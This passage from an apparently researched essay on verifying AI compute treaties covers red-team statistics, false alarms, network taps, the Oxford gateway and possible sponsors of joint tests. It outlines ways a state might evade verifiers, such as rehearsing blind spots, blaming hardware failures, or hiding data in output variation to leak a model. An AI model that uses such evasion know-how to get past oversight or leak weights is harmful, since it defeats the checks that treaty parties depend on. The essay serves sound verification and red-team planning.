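The bound covers only the kinds of cheating that the testers tried. If they divide 300 violations equally among ten methods, each method gets 30 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for the method that is hardest to detect is below about 9.5%. That is the relevant figure because a state would choose the method most likely to work.

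Verification researchers also use the 3/n rule for a different purpose, to estimate how many of an operator's records could be false. Cankaya calculates that if 300 random checks of the records find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are false. This assumes that a check always exposes a false record, which needs to be tested in trials with deliberate violations. If one kind of false record always passes the check, the verifier couldn't tell how common it is even after 300,000 clean checks.

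The testers should also fix the number of trials beforehand, since a team that can stop at any time will be tempted to stop after a lucky run. If the builders change the system after a miss, the testers have to restart the count, because the earlier catches came from the old version.

### False alarms and faults that nobody can explain

A blind trial has to include weeks in which the operator obeys the rules, because a verifier could catch every violation by raising an alarm every week. The verifier has to treat these weeks exactly like the others. It should also decide in advance how large a mismatch triggers an alarm. Otherwise it could measure its detection rate at a sensitive setting and its false alarm rate at a tolerant one.

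The same formula applies to false alarms, but a treaty may need a much lower rate. Suppose a verifier gives a weekly verdict on each of 50 data centres, or 2,600 verdicts a year. After 300 honest weeks without a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 1%, which could still mean 26 false accusations a year. Testers would need about 7,800 honest weeks without a false alarm to bring the bound down to one a year, and friendly operators could supply those weeks by running 150 clusters for a year.

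The two sides also need a way to find the cause of an alarm. Cankaya points out that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Exposure deters much less if the operator can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a breach. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until the cause is clear.

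The operator could plausibly blame a suspicious irregularity on a hardware failure. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

A blind trial could count a violation as caught only if the verifier persuades a neutral panel. The operator's staff could offer any innocent explanation, and the panel would not know in which weeks the operator had complied. Detection rates would probably be lower than in a test that counts every alarm as a success, but they would be closer to what a government could use in a diplomatic dispute.

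### Why a state is harder to stop than a red team

A red team has a deadline and a limited number of attempts, whereas a state can practise for years on its own copies of the system and save whatever works for later.

This makes a large difference even if the state's specialists are no cleverer than the red team. Suppose that one idea for an attack in every hundred would defeat the system. A red team that has time to try 30 ideas has only about a 26% chance of finding one that works, so it would probably report that the system had held. A state that tries 500 has a chance of more than 99%. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each idea as independent.)

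Cankaya replies that each time the state cheats, it still has to get past every layer of checks on the real system at once. It also has to keep the verifier's devices producing believable records, since missing records would be suspicious.

This is a strong reply if escaping detection is partly a matter of luck each time. A system with only a 10% chance of detecting a violation each week would catch about 94% of violations that lasted 26 weeks, and several layers would catch more.

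But a state that can practice relies much less on luck. Suppose the system has a blind spot, and the state has found a method that works every time on its own copies of the system. If the copies are accurate, the method will work as well in the twenty-sixth week as in the first. Extra weeks help the verifier only if something changes in a way the state could not rehearse, such as which records the verifier picks or which components it removes for examination.

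Two layers can also fail together if they run on the same chip, share software or depend on the same guards, because they may then have the same weakness. Cankaya's design tries to avoid this by using computers with different hardware, software and supply chains. A red team should look for what those computers still have in common and report whether each attack defeated one layer or several.

The reply also fails when a state needs to evade detection only once. A treaty may limit total computing over months, which gives the verifier many chances to detect a violation, but a state that only needs to carry one finished model out of a building might have to evade detection just once. An operator that can explain away whatever the verifier notices does not need to evade detection at all.

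Testers can narrow the gap by making the red team's position more like a state's. They can give it copies of the equipment and months of private practice, and let it take only its most reliable attacks into the blind trial. They can also give it the best available AI models. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release early in the year and reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A system that survived a red team without such models may not survive one that has them, so testers would need to repeat the tests as models improve. None of this would reproduce a state's influence over suppliers or its ability to recruit a verifier's staff.

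### Network taps, the Oxford gateway and the "Glass Perimeter"

A hard test is most needed for designs that the pilots with willing operators did not use. The AViD workshop's organisers judged that attestation from inside an adversary's data centre is probably not enough on its own against a state. They expected measurements from outside the machines to resist some kinds of manipulation better.

The test could use network taps combined with recomputation, as in the pilot that Amodo is building. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data centre itself. Even with 100 times the expected traffic, the parts for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, while xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion.

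Taps on the links inside a data centre would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the total, and would miss some of the traffic. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, which simple optical taps cannot read. Google links some of its chips in groups of more than 9,000, so a leading training run could take place entirely within one group and send no traffic through taps placed between groups. A test on a single rack would reveal little about this problem. Cankaya suggests starting with a cluster that only answers users' queries, which is sensible for a first demonstration but leaves out the training runs that would be most important for a treaty to limit.

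The Oxford design by Cankaya and colleagues is a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It records hashes of the traffic and is meant to remove hidden messages by sending data on a fixed schedule and replacing optional values in the address information with random ones. To prevent either side from choosing the random values alone, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

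A demonstration device would mainly require a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Cankaya and colleagues don't estimate its cost. The smallest useful version would need one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the records. They think this version would represent larger systems fairly well, though physical security would be a much bigger problem at full scale.

Their paper also gives a red team an obvious place to start. Because AI outputs vary slightly between honest runs, an operator might be able to hide data in the variation. In the worst case they consider, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect exact recomputation to prevent most of this leakage. A red team could measure how much data still gets through, which would be far more useful than a general verdict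 that the gateway is secure.

One plain-language account calls Cankaya's full system of taps and a sealed computing room the "Glass Perimeter", because the boundary between the two sides is optical fibre. The system is the most complete of the candidates but also the furthest from a full test. Nobody has built the gateway's traffic-cleaning function into the fixed circuit that Cankaya thinks a treaty would need. Supporting measures such as memory wipes are also at an early stage, and samdorey has so far reported mainly on their speed.

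A test of the whole system would have to include disputes. Cankaya wants the sealed room to hold each side's own computer and at least one computer that a third party trusts. In a blind trial, testers could deliberately make one of these computers fail, to see whether the parties can work out what happened without revealing the operator's secrets.

No red-team results had been reported for any of these designs when their developers last described them. In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues said their gateway still needed practical validation and called for specialists to attack it. Cankaya's later draft describing the full system lists red-teaming as future work. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo has reported that red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Lucid plans to build recomputation systems that its partners can attack. Its own testbed was running when Amodo wrote about it, some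 time after late July 2026, but neither company gave results. It is unclear whether anyone had attacked one of the tap-based designs by December.

### Who could sponsor a joint test

Private money could pay for the early steps. The AViD organisers offered quick research grants. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was inviting proposals on AI verification and offering winners a $10,000 honorarium and help finding funds and a team. Such sums might pay for a review or a small prototype, but are unlikely to cover a long red-team exercise with physical access to modern GPUs.

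Governments are more plausible sponsors for such a test, and a publicly funded institute already hosts Lucid. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* urges the British government to join existing projects through its AI Security Institute before starting its own. Its author, tomsmilton, runs Amodo, which could benefit from government funding, but the suggestion is reasonable. A government institute could employ attackers with security clearances and would not depend on the builder for income.

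A trial between the United States and China would need both governments' consent and probably a host that neither controls. Singapore could be the host, since its AI Safety Institute has already taken part in a Gemini pilot, though there is no sign that it has offered. The test site could be a small version of the data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues, which both sides would have verified and which could run calculations on secret data. Shih and colleagues say practical arrangements between the two countries will require testing and contact with the public authorities.

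If joint sponsorship has to wait, the two countries could test separately, following the approach in Sheehan's essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If a design is public, American and Chinese teams can each build copies and attack them at home without signing an agreement. They could then compare detection rates and false alarms while keeping their best attacks secret. Neither would have to trust the other's figures, because each could repeat the trials with its own red team.
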